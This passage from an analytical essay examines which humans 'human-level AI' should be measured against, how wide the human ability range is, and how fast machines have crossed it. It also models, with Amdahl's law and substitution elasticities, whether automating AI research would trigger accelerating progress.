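| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
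| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and the choice greatly affects the scores. GPT-5 gets 90% if we count only the first four abilities and 35% if we count only the other six, while GPT-4 gets 45% and 15%. A system could also score 90% in total despite a crippling gap, such as a form of amnesia that leaves it unable to store new memories.

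*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with specifying its reference group precisely. But a "well-educated adult" who scores 100% has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a degree requires. The sample questions include an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and many graduates couldn't answer all three. Still, the standard is lower than the combined knowledge of all educated people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "superhuman aggregate".

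The standard is much higher in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of predictions about AI. It requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The AGI may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so later human improvement doesn't raise the threshold. A footnote words the threshold differently, as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

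The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also requires AGI to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, comparing machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) quote this comparison in *Unsocial Intelligence* and doubt that anyone could turn it into a measurement.

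| Reference human | Implied test | Does anyone claim a pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Median skilled adult (Morris and colleagues) | At least the 50th percentile of people who have the skill, on most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues said "not yet" in 2023; Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed AGI that year, but on a looser definition |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks on ten abilities | Not for GPT-5, at 57% |
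| 90th-percentile professional (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | The survey treats it as a future event |
| Best human experts (AI Futures Project) | At least as good at virtually all cognitive tasks | The group treats it as a future event |
| All of humanity combined (Bostrom) | No agreed test | Nobody could check such a claim |

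Greg Brockman's "AGI era" doesn't fit neatly into any row, because OpenAI's charter doesn't say which humans it means.

### The best of eight billion

Walsh asked whether a machine has to exceed the average person or the smartest one ever. If ability follows a bell curve, we can calculate how far apart the two are. The best person in a group of *N* should be near the level that only one person in *N* exceeds. Researchers usually give the distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of spread that equals 15 points on the IQ scale.

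| Group | Standard deviations from average to best | Same level as an IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 2.3 | 135 |
| 1 million people | 4.8 | 171 |
| 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive | 6.3 | 195 |
| 117 billion people, roughly everyone ever born | 6.7 | 201 |

On this scale it hardly matters whether we mean the smartest person alive or the smartest ever, since the two are only six IQ points apart. About 7% of all the people ever born are alive now. If conditions had always been the same, the smartest person ever would have a 7% chance of being among them. The true chance may be higher, because raw scores on IQ tests have risen over the last century, as Walsh mentions.

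Like IQ scores, these figures measure how rare a person is, not how much ability they have. Someone at 6.7 is about 15 times as rare as someone at 6.3, but that doesn't make them 6% more able. The difference between rarity and amount is easier to see with height, which has its own unit. If men's heights followed a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, a one-in-eight-billion man would be 219 cm tall, only a quarter taller than average. The best of eight billion people at proving theorems is just as rare, but may have proved hundreds, while the average person has proved no original theorem.

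The bell curve is also an assumption this far above the average. Suppose testers base their norms on a sample of 2,000 people. Only about one such sample in 16 would include anyone more than four standard deviations above the average, so the testers would have no data on the curve's shape at six.

### Better than the best human at everything

"Better than the best human" can mean better overall than any one person, or better at every task than the best person at that task. The second standard is far more demanding. Suppose a machine scores 7 out of 10 at chess, medicine and translation, while a chess champion, a doctor and a translator each score 10 in their own field and 2 in the other two. With equal weights, the machine averages 7 and each person averages 4.7, so the machine is better overall than any of them. But it loses to the specialist at every task. To meet the second standard, it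 would have to beat each specialist in their own field, which amounts to beating an imaginary person who scores 10 at all three.

Chalmers's AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent individual, while AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey has to beat strong specialists in every field. A machine could therefore exceed every living person in overall ability, and so count as AI+, without meeting the survey's definition of AGI.

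If ten abilities were independent, the chance of a person being in the top 1% in all of them would be (1/100)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The chance that even one of the 117 billion people ever born was like this would be about one in a billion. But people's abilities correlate, which makes such a person far more likely. The following figures assume that each ability follows a bell curve and that the correlation is the same between every pair of abilities.

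| Correlation | Above average in all ten | Top 1% in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |

With a correlation of 0.5, about 75,000 people alive today would be in the top 1% in all ten abilities. So some people would be excellent at everything on the list, though even being above average at everything would be unusual. Almost certainly, nobody is the best at everything. With the same correlation, somebody at the one-in-eight-billion level in one ability has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching that level in a second. Typically, they would be about as good at the second as the best person in a group of 1,300.

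For acquired skills, time limits people more than talent does. If it takes five years to become good at an occupation, a forty-year career has room for eight, so nobody could reach the top tenth of every profession. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly object to definitions that require AGI to be good at everything, since people differ in how many things they are good at. A language model's training covers hundreds of occupations at once, so a model can be fairly good at all of them before it is the best at any. This is one reason the composite human is a poor guide to how a machine compares with real people.

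### What each choice does to the tipping-point claim

The tipping-point claim could be true for one of these reference humans and false for another.

A tipping point at human level is least plausible if "human" means the average adult, who couldn't improve a leading AI system. A machine at that level might answer customers or check data, and the income might pay for more research, but the machine wouldn't supply better designs. Similarly, a company that hired a million more average adults would get a lot of work done but wouldn't necessarily find a better way to train its models.

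A machine at the level of AI researchers could supply designs without being able to do everything a well-educated adult can. A deaf researcher can design a training method, so a low score for hearing wouldn't rule a machine out. An inability to store new memories might, since research projects can last for months. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people and thereby create markedly more advanced systems, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) likewise defines its highest level by the ability to evolve without human intervention, rather than by a percentile of human performance.

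Even Morris and colleagues, who define their levels by percentile, suggest that progress might accelerate particularly once systems gain a specific ability, that of learning new skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes AI research. A machine would most likely surpass many strong AI researchers before it surpassed the last of the lawyers and accountants. If machines that good at research do speed up AI progress, the acceleration would probably begin before AGI in this sense arrived, and AGI would be a result of it.

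Machines would reach humanity's combined output later still. Very little of that output is AI research, though, so the combined output of AI researchers is a more relevant threshold. Suppose that machines now do 1% as much research as those people and that the amount grows tenfold every year. The machines would add 10% to the human effort after one year, 100% after two and 1,000% after three. At the two-year mark, total effort would be double what the humans do alone, but the pace of growth wouldn't change.

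### Groups of people and groups of machines

People rarely design AI systems alone, so it is odd to compare a machine with one person. Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33, measure machines against a single well-educated adult. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find the same individualism in testing, where researchers usually give a benchmark to one model working alone. They think it plausible that a focus on collective intelligence would have led to very different AI systems.

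Any tipping point set at the level of an individual is open to a serious objection. A machine that matches a company's best engineer has matched one member of a team, and the team relies on other people's chips, data and published ideas. The machine might make the team faster without being able to replace it.

But machines can work in groups too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people, and lists collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to it. OpenAI's five-tier scale of progress similarly had a tier for AI that does the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Google DeepMind's levels (Morris and colleagues) had no such tier.

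Genewein and colleagues calculate how large a group of machines might become. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms do the same job with a third of the computation. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of AI work that can be done by 11.25 a year, which the team rounds down to ten. If all three lasted ten years, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for each one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Even if investment stopped growing, the team would expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall by three quarters each year, to about a millionth of its starting level after ten years.

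These numbers are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues give reasons the real ones may be lower. More advanced systems may need far more computing power per copy, and companies may use much of the added computing power for research instead of running more copies.

Many copies also don't necessarily make a capable group. Copies that always make the same mistake can't correct it by voting. People in a team differ in training and experience, while copies of a model start out identical, though a company can give them different information and jobs. Ten billion copies of a system that can't do AI research might still be unable to do it together. But once one copy can do it, a group of copies could outnumber any human research team almost immediately.

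A fair comparison would therefore compare one group with another and state what each may use. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit is a step in this direction. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, instead allowed the person to have help. It required an AGI to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, against someone in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics.

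### How far forecasts move with the definition

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI, judged against strong professionals in every office job, at 2050. The median superforecaster, a person chosen for accurate past predictions, put it at 2047. The survey also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so changing the human comparison moved the date by about twenty years.

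The choice of human doesn't explain the whole difference. The AGI question also had a cost limit, and it was about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. The AGI dates are also conditional on this agreement coming before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The experts gave 2050 as the year by which the conditional probability reaches 50%, and 2065 as the year by which it reaches 75%. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not somewhere between those two years.

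Small differences in a definition's wording can change a forecast as much as the choice of human does. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" is incomplete until somebody says how many tasks can be left out. Suppose machines trail the best experts on 20% of tasks today, and this share halves every two years. Machines would then match or surpass the experts on 95% of tasks in four years, but would take almost nine years to do so on 99%.

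| Share of tasks on which machines match the best experts | Years from now |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 95% | 4 |
| 99% | 8.6 |
| 99.9% | 15.3 |

All four could pass for "virtually all", and two forecasters who expected exactly the same progress could give dates 13 years apart.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition of AGI used on the forecasting site Metaculus may be too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. It is also too loose, because it omits long projects and new scientific insights, so a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median chance of 25% that AGI by this definition would exist by 2048. The superforecasters of 2026 also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The 2026 definition leaves out robots and adds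 every office profession, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from new evidence and how much from the new wording.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tries to avoid this problem by following individual researchers who have published several forecasts under similar definitions. Their shared definition is that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. If a researcher keeps to that definition but changes the forecast date, the change reflects a new opinion about AI rather than a new choice of which humans the machine has to surpass.

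## How wide is the human range, and how quickly do machines cross it?

If the average adult and the best expert have almost the same ability, machines will pass both at nearly the same time, and it hardly matters which of them we use to define human-level intelligence. If their abilities are far apart, machines could take decades to get from one level to the other.

### The village idiot beside Einstein

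The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that people are close together in intelligence. His 2008 post *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how he thinks intelligence looks in everyday life, since we only deal with other people. The second is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and it continues far to the right. Bostrom also used this comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

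Scott Alexander describes what this would mean for AI in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If machines reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, they might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

Yudkowsky thinks the human range is narrow mainly because all human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes differ only by what he calls "engine tweaks". He gives an evolutionary argument for this in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and each occurs independently in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 would then have a working organ, so selection could hardly favour it. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from parts that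 nearly everyone in the species already has. Yudkowsky (2006) concludes that the range from village idiot to Einstein is "a small dot" on the range from amoeba to human.

He also argues that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, because human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over food, and a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is a good reason to think that machines can go far beyond people, but it is little evidence of how far apart people are. His remark that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot is also little evidence of this, since a chimpanzee couldn't tell a chess champion from a beginner either, though the champion would win every game.

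When Yudkowsky showed the picture at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Their disagreement is about distances, so settling it requires at least an interval scale, and animal data show how much the choice of scale matters. Alexander tries the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (threefold against fivefold).

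### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the argument from similar brains fails even if the brains are as similar as Yudkowsky says. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which takes only an afternoon to fix because somebody has already done nearly all the design work. A person building a car from scratch might conclude that once it can match the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest, but that may take two centuries of engineering.

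People could differ for the same reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection removes them only gradually, so some brains will always work worse than others of the same design. We would see this variation whether the design was easy or hard to improve. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of dead brains long ago without quickly reaching those of living ones.

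Her argument shows that similar brains don't imply a quick crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that variation among people is little evidence of how fast AI will progress. A weak machine is sometimes like the broken rocket car. If a language model performs badly only because its developers trained it too briefly, they can improve it by training it longer, without a new design.

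### How much people differ in what they produce

We can measure human differences more directly by looking at what people produce. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. AI Impacts cites this finding and a similar but disputed claim about programmers. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while somebody scored 100. All these people were good enough to enter the field, so the gap between the best and the average adult should be wider.

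A tenfold gap in output doesn't require a tenfold gap in any ability, though. Suppose publishing a paper depends on eight things, such as choosing a problem, solving it and writing up the answer, and a researcher's output is proportional to the product of their levels in all eight. A researcher who is a third better than a colleague at each will produce (4/3)<sup>8</sup>, or almost exactly ten, times as much. AI Impacts also acknowledges that much of the difference may come from learning or motivation.

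This helps reconcile the two sides. Einstein's brain can be a slightly altered version of the common design, as Yudkowsky says, even though his output is far beyond most people's. Similarly, runners' bodies are built alike, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners do. The tipping-point claim depends on how long it takes to build machines that cross this range, which we can't learn by comparing people's brains or output.

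### Crossing times in games and image recognition

AI Impacts used the history of AI to study how quickly machines cross the human range. For each task, its researchers picked a weak human performance and the best one on record, then found the years in which machines first passed each. They published most of the results in October 2020.

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which are about 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A program seems to have reached 800 in 1957, and Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was still Garry Kasparov's 2,851. The 1957 figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source for it. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov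 does not mark the end point, because the winner of one match may not be the stronger player overall.

Estimates of how well early Go programs played are informed guesses. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, so 2017 is a reasonable date for when programs surpassed the best human.

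The dates for draughts are based on matches against people. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, when it could beat novices. In 1994 Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title, but Tinsley may still have been the better player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its data "somewhat unreliable".

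Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five volunteers, the researchers and some friends, took the same test and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The best human, a trained annotator, was wrong 5.1% of the time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) dates the crossing from 2012, when AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, to 2015, when a newer network reached 4.5%.

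| Task | First attempt to weak human level | Weak human level to beyond the best | Further progress recorded by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
| Draughts | 4 to 5 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, until researchers solved the game |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | 3 years |
| ImageNet | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | 5 years |

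In the computer game StarCraft, programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

The three board games are strong evidence against a general rule that machines cross the human range very quickly. They are weaker evidence about how wide that range is compared with the range of ability below it, because in chess there is hardly any ability below the human range. Alexander suggests that the worst human players may be nearly as bad as it is possible to be. The first complete chess program was probably already at beginner level, whereas image recognition took at least 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

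### Chess progress before and after the human level

The chess ratings also allow a direct test of whether progress speeds up once machines pass people. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that in 1984, when machines were in the middle of crossing the human range, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 1,631. AI Impacts gives 3,558 for the best one in July 2020.

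| Period | Best program's rating | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,631 to 2,902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 |

Chess programs improved fastest between the level of an average player and that of a champion, and slightly more slowly after that. These rates are rough, because the first rating is doubtful and programs and people were rated on different sets of games, but there is no sign of a jump at the human level. Bostrom's hardware argument and Walsh both predict this, because people kept designing the programs after the programs had beaten them, and a program that plays better than Carlsen is no better at writing chess programs. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that passing people is enough by itself to change the pace, but it doesn't show what would happen with machines that can do the design work.

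### Width divided by pace

A crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the pace of progress. In chess, machines took 49 years to cross a range of about 2,100 points, gaining an average of 43 points a year. If they had improved twice as fast, they would have crossed it in half the time, even though human players would have differed just as much in skill.

The pace depends on how much people invest in the machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish and estimates that faster hardware accounts for 30 to 50% of its gains in rating, and better algorithms for the rest. If hardware had contributed 40% throughout the history of computer chess, doubling its yearly contribution would have raised programs' gains to about 60 points a year and cut the time they took to cross the human range from 49 years to 35. AI companies now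 spend far more than the builders of chess programs ever did, so a shorter crossing today doesn't show that people are closer together in intelligence than Hofstadter thought.

The measured width of the human range also depends on how much effort people have put into a task. Millions of people play chess, and the champions have practised since childhood, but hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet pictures. The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person, the best of the trained annotators, who had practised on a few hundred images. If thousands of people had competed at labelling for years, the best rate might have been much lower, and machines would have taken longer to beat it. The 2015 date for machines beating the human error rate is also uncertain because the annotator labelled only 1,500 images. The true error rate could be from about 4.0% to 6.2%, which includes the network's 4.5%.

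Tasks also differ because most of them mix several skills. In 2017, Alexander thought self-driving cars were already better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but much worse at coping with ice or an animal in the road. Overall, he placed them between the worst human drivers and the best. A machine like this stays in the human range until its worst skill improves, however far ahead it is in the others. He was still surprised that such mixtures so often average out within the human range.

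How quickly machines cross the human range also depends on the method. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* recounts that every team in the ImageNet contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet, a type of neural network that learns its own visual features, then cut the error by more than a third within a year. The median volunteer was wrong 19% of the time, so one change of method took machines from clearly worse than the volunteers to better than most of them. In Go, programs took nearly thirty years to cross the earlier part of the range. No program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, but six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

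### Crossings since 2025

ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score was about 4% in March 2025. Two results in February 2026, 72.9% and 84.6%, passed the human average, and by September 2026 the best score was 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table.

So machines went from almost complete failure to well above the average test-taker in eleven months. This isn't quite a crossing time in AI Impacts' sense, because some test-takers may have scored close to 4% and others more than 95%. But if machines covered even most of the human range in a year and a half, they were many times faster than in chess.

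Progress then seems to have slowed. From March 2025 to February 2026 the odds of solving a task rose from 24 to 1 against to more than 5 to 1 in favour, a factor of about 130, or about 56% a month. Over the next seven months they rose to 19 to 1 in favour, a factor of about 3.5, or about 19% a month. This is weak evidence of a real slowdown, because a few faulty or ambiguous puzzles could keep any system short of 100%. A test with a maximum score also can't show a runaway above the human level, even if there is one.

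The July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad raises the same difficulty. Seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, and two companies claimed perfect scores for their AI systems. The contestants are secondary-school students who have made their national teams, so if the companies' claims are right, the systems equalled the best 1% of a very select group. We can't tell from the scores whether the systems are slightly or vastly better than those seven students, because nobody can score more than full marks.

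The olympiad also shows why it can be hard to date the start of a crossing. The average adult would probably solve none of the six problems, so a system that could reliably solve one had already passed most of humanity. Nearly the whole scale, from one problem to six, lies between the average adult and the best students, so for olympiad problems it is accurate to place Einstein far to the right of the average person.

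### Which tasks get measured

How long machines seem to take to cross the human range depends partly on which tasks people choose to test. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that people compete with computers only where both "plausibly have a fighting chance". Nobody holds contests between accountants and spreadsheets, for example. As a result, there are few records for tasks such as arithmetic, where machines crossed the range almost at once, and the published crossing times are longer than typical ones.

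Other omissions have the opposite effect and make crossings look faster than they are. A list of completed crossings leaves out the slowest tasks, because machines are still crossing the human range on them. AI Impacts had the impression that robots were still at the clumsy end of the human range at handling objects, and that nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon. This bias is strongest for tasks on which machines entered the human range recently. Suppose that machines enter the range on ten tasks in 2020, and that the crossings take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years. By 2026 only three will have finished, with an average of 4 years, although the average for all ten is 11.

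Test designers add to the effect when they look for problems that people can solve and current AI can't. Machines then start near zero by design, and companies have an obvious target. ARC-AGI-2 is a test of this sort, so the speed at which machines crossed the human range on it may not be typical of abilities that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Some projects also test their machines only against experts. If nobody tested the early versions against ordinary people, we can't tell when the crossing began. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to extend AI Impacts' work to more skills, ran into this problem.

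A machine that beats people on a benchmark may still be worse than them at the ability the benchmark is named for. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed recognition models in real-world use years after the models passed them on ImageNet, even though models did well on datasets that researchers had designed to be difficult. One explanation the article offers is that nobody had measured how hard the images were for people. If most of the images in a test are easy, a machine can match a person's average score while failing on the hard ones, and the three-year crossing on ImageNet would then cover only the easy part of vision.

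### Was parity brief?

Bostrom claimed that parity is brief, and illustrated this with fourteen years of faster hardware. Whether the data support him depends on which humans he meant. Chess programs were already above the average player in 1984, and one of them, Rybka, passed the highest human rating in 2006, so parity lasted at least 22 years. Only nine of those years came after Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. In Go, AlphaGo surpassed the best player less than two years after a program first beat a professional on equal terms.

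Chess also shows a weakness in Bostrom's reasoning. At his rate of one doubling every two years, hardware would have become about 2,000 times faster in those 22 years. That speedup and better algorithms took programs from somewhat above the average player to just above the champion. A machine can therefore think a hundred times faster than before and still be well inside the human range, at least on tasks where each extra point of skill takes exponentially more computation.

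Recent results fit Yudkowsky's view better. Machines crossed the human range on ARC-AGI-2 in eighteen months, but that benchmark tests one kind of puzzle, and he was writing about intellectual competition in general. He also now relies less on a single scale of intelligence. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its case on AI getting better at an ever wider range of skills.

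For overall ability, the length of the period again depends on the reference human. Language models had met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's loose standard, roughly an unskilled adult, by 2023. In 2026, they were still only forecast to meet the AI Futures Project's standard, the best experts. Measured between those two levels, parity has lasted at least three years so far. That is far longer than Alexander's one day between the average person and Einstein, but well within Bostrom's fourteen years.

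## Does the threshold lie in replacing people in AI research?

A threshold at human level doesn't have to involve a scale of intelligence. AI research consists of many tasks, and while people still have to do some of them, research can't go much faster than those people do. Once machines can do all of the tasks, research no longer has to wait for anyone, and its pace could change abruptly. "Human level" then means able to replace people at every task on one list. This resembles dominance on a list drawn up for a stated purpose, though machines don't strictly have to match people at each task. A program that succeeds only once in ten attempts can replace a person if each attempt takes a minute and successes are easy to recognise.

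### The bottleneck formula

Suppose people used to do all the work in one unit of time. Machines now do a share *s* of it *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed. The work takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If machines do 90% of the work 20 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.045, or 0.145, of the original time, and the speedup is about 6.9. If they do that 90% instantly, the speedup is 1/0.1, or 10.

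| Share of the work that machines do | Speedup if machines are 20 times as fast | Speedup if machines are 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 |

Replacing people in the last 1% of the work speeds up the work as a whole by only a fifth if machines are 20 times as fast as people, but elevenfold if they are 1,000 times as fast. A sharp change at the end therefore requires machines enormously faster than people.

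The pace of research also rises well before machines do all the work. If the work consists of ten equal tasks, and each takes almost no time once machines take it over, the pace doubles after five tasks, reaches five times the original after eight and ten times after nine. Handing over the tenth task removes the limit that the remaining human work puts on the pace.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law in its own work. As its Claude models write more code, the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

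### Experiments and computing power

The speed of AI research also depends on computers, since even the cleverest researcher has to train models to test a new training method. Suppose that experiments take up 30% of a research project's time and people's tasks the other 70%. If machines do nine-tenths of people's tasks instantly, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. If they do all of them instantly, it goes 3.3 times as fast. Automating the last tenth therefore adds less than a quarter to the pace, because the experiments still take as long as before.

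Experiments use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models took only 10%.

An episode in August 2026 suggests that chips were still scarce at OpenAI. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips used for one kind of training on them fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, as we would expect if they had more experiments planned than chips to run them on.

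The 30% in the example isn't fixed, since better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments, and companies keep buying chips. But some improvements may be useless without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability depends on *A*, the quality of its algorithms, and *T*, the computing power used to train it. Capability equals the smaller of the two multiplied by *T*, so if both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers raised *A* to 1,000, capability would stay at 100, but if *T* also doubled, it would rise to 400. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this effect.

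### What the economic models assume

Applying Amdahl's law to research means assuming that every project needs the same amount of coding, thinking and writing. But when coding becomes easier, researchers can do more of it, for instance by testing ideas they would once have only discussed. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and high for butter and margarine.

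Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing non-profit METR, applied this idea to a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as much code a day to its products and tools as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI sped up only the coding. The ceilings in the table follow from his equation.

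| σ | Most that unlimited coding speed could raise a researcher's output | Coding speedup needed to explain eight times the code | Rise in the researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | None is enough | – |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 23 times | 2.75 times |
| 1 | No limit | 8 times | 2.83 times |
| 2 | No limit | 4.8 times | 2.91 times |

When σ is 0, Amdahl's law applies, and even instant coding could only double the amount of code. So if Anthropic's new code is comparable with its old code, the fixed recipe is wrong. If σ is 1 or more, research output could rise without limit while people still did half the tasks, and nothing special would happen when machines took over the last task. The case for a threshold at the last human task therefore depends on σ being below 1. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would mean that researchers now spend very little time on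 code, but σ could still be above or below 1.

The code may not be comparable, though. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range would reduce the estimated rise in a researcher's output to about twofold. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and these may contribute little to research. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

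Even a much more productive researcher has to share the company's computers. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. On this formula, with computing power fixed, a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase in output, and a tenfold rise would take a 66-fold increase. Unlike the example with experiments, this formula sets no absolute limit, but each further gain in pace requires a much larger gain in labour.

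### When progress sustains itself

Research can speed up without reaching self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a rise in the growth rate that continues without any increase in outside inputs, such as staff or chips. AI research could be fully automated and still not accelerate in this sense if ideas become harder to find as quickly as Thorstad expects.

Their test is whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

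- how much better algorithms become when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another. If the product is above 1, an improvement in the algorithms leads to a further improvement large enough to keep growth speeding up.

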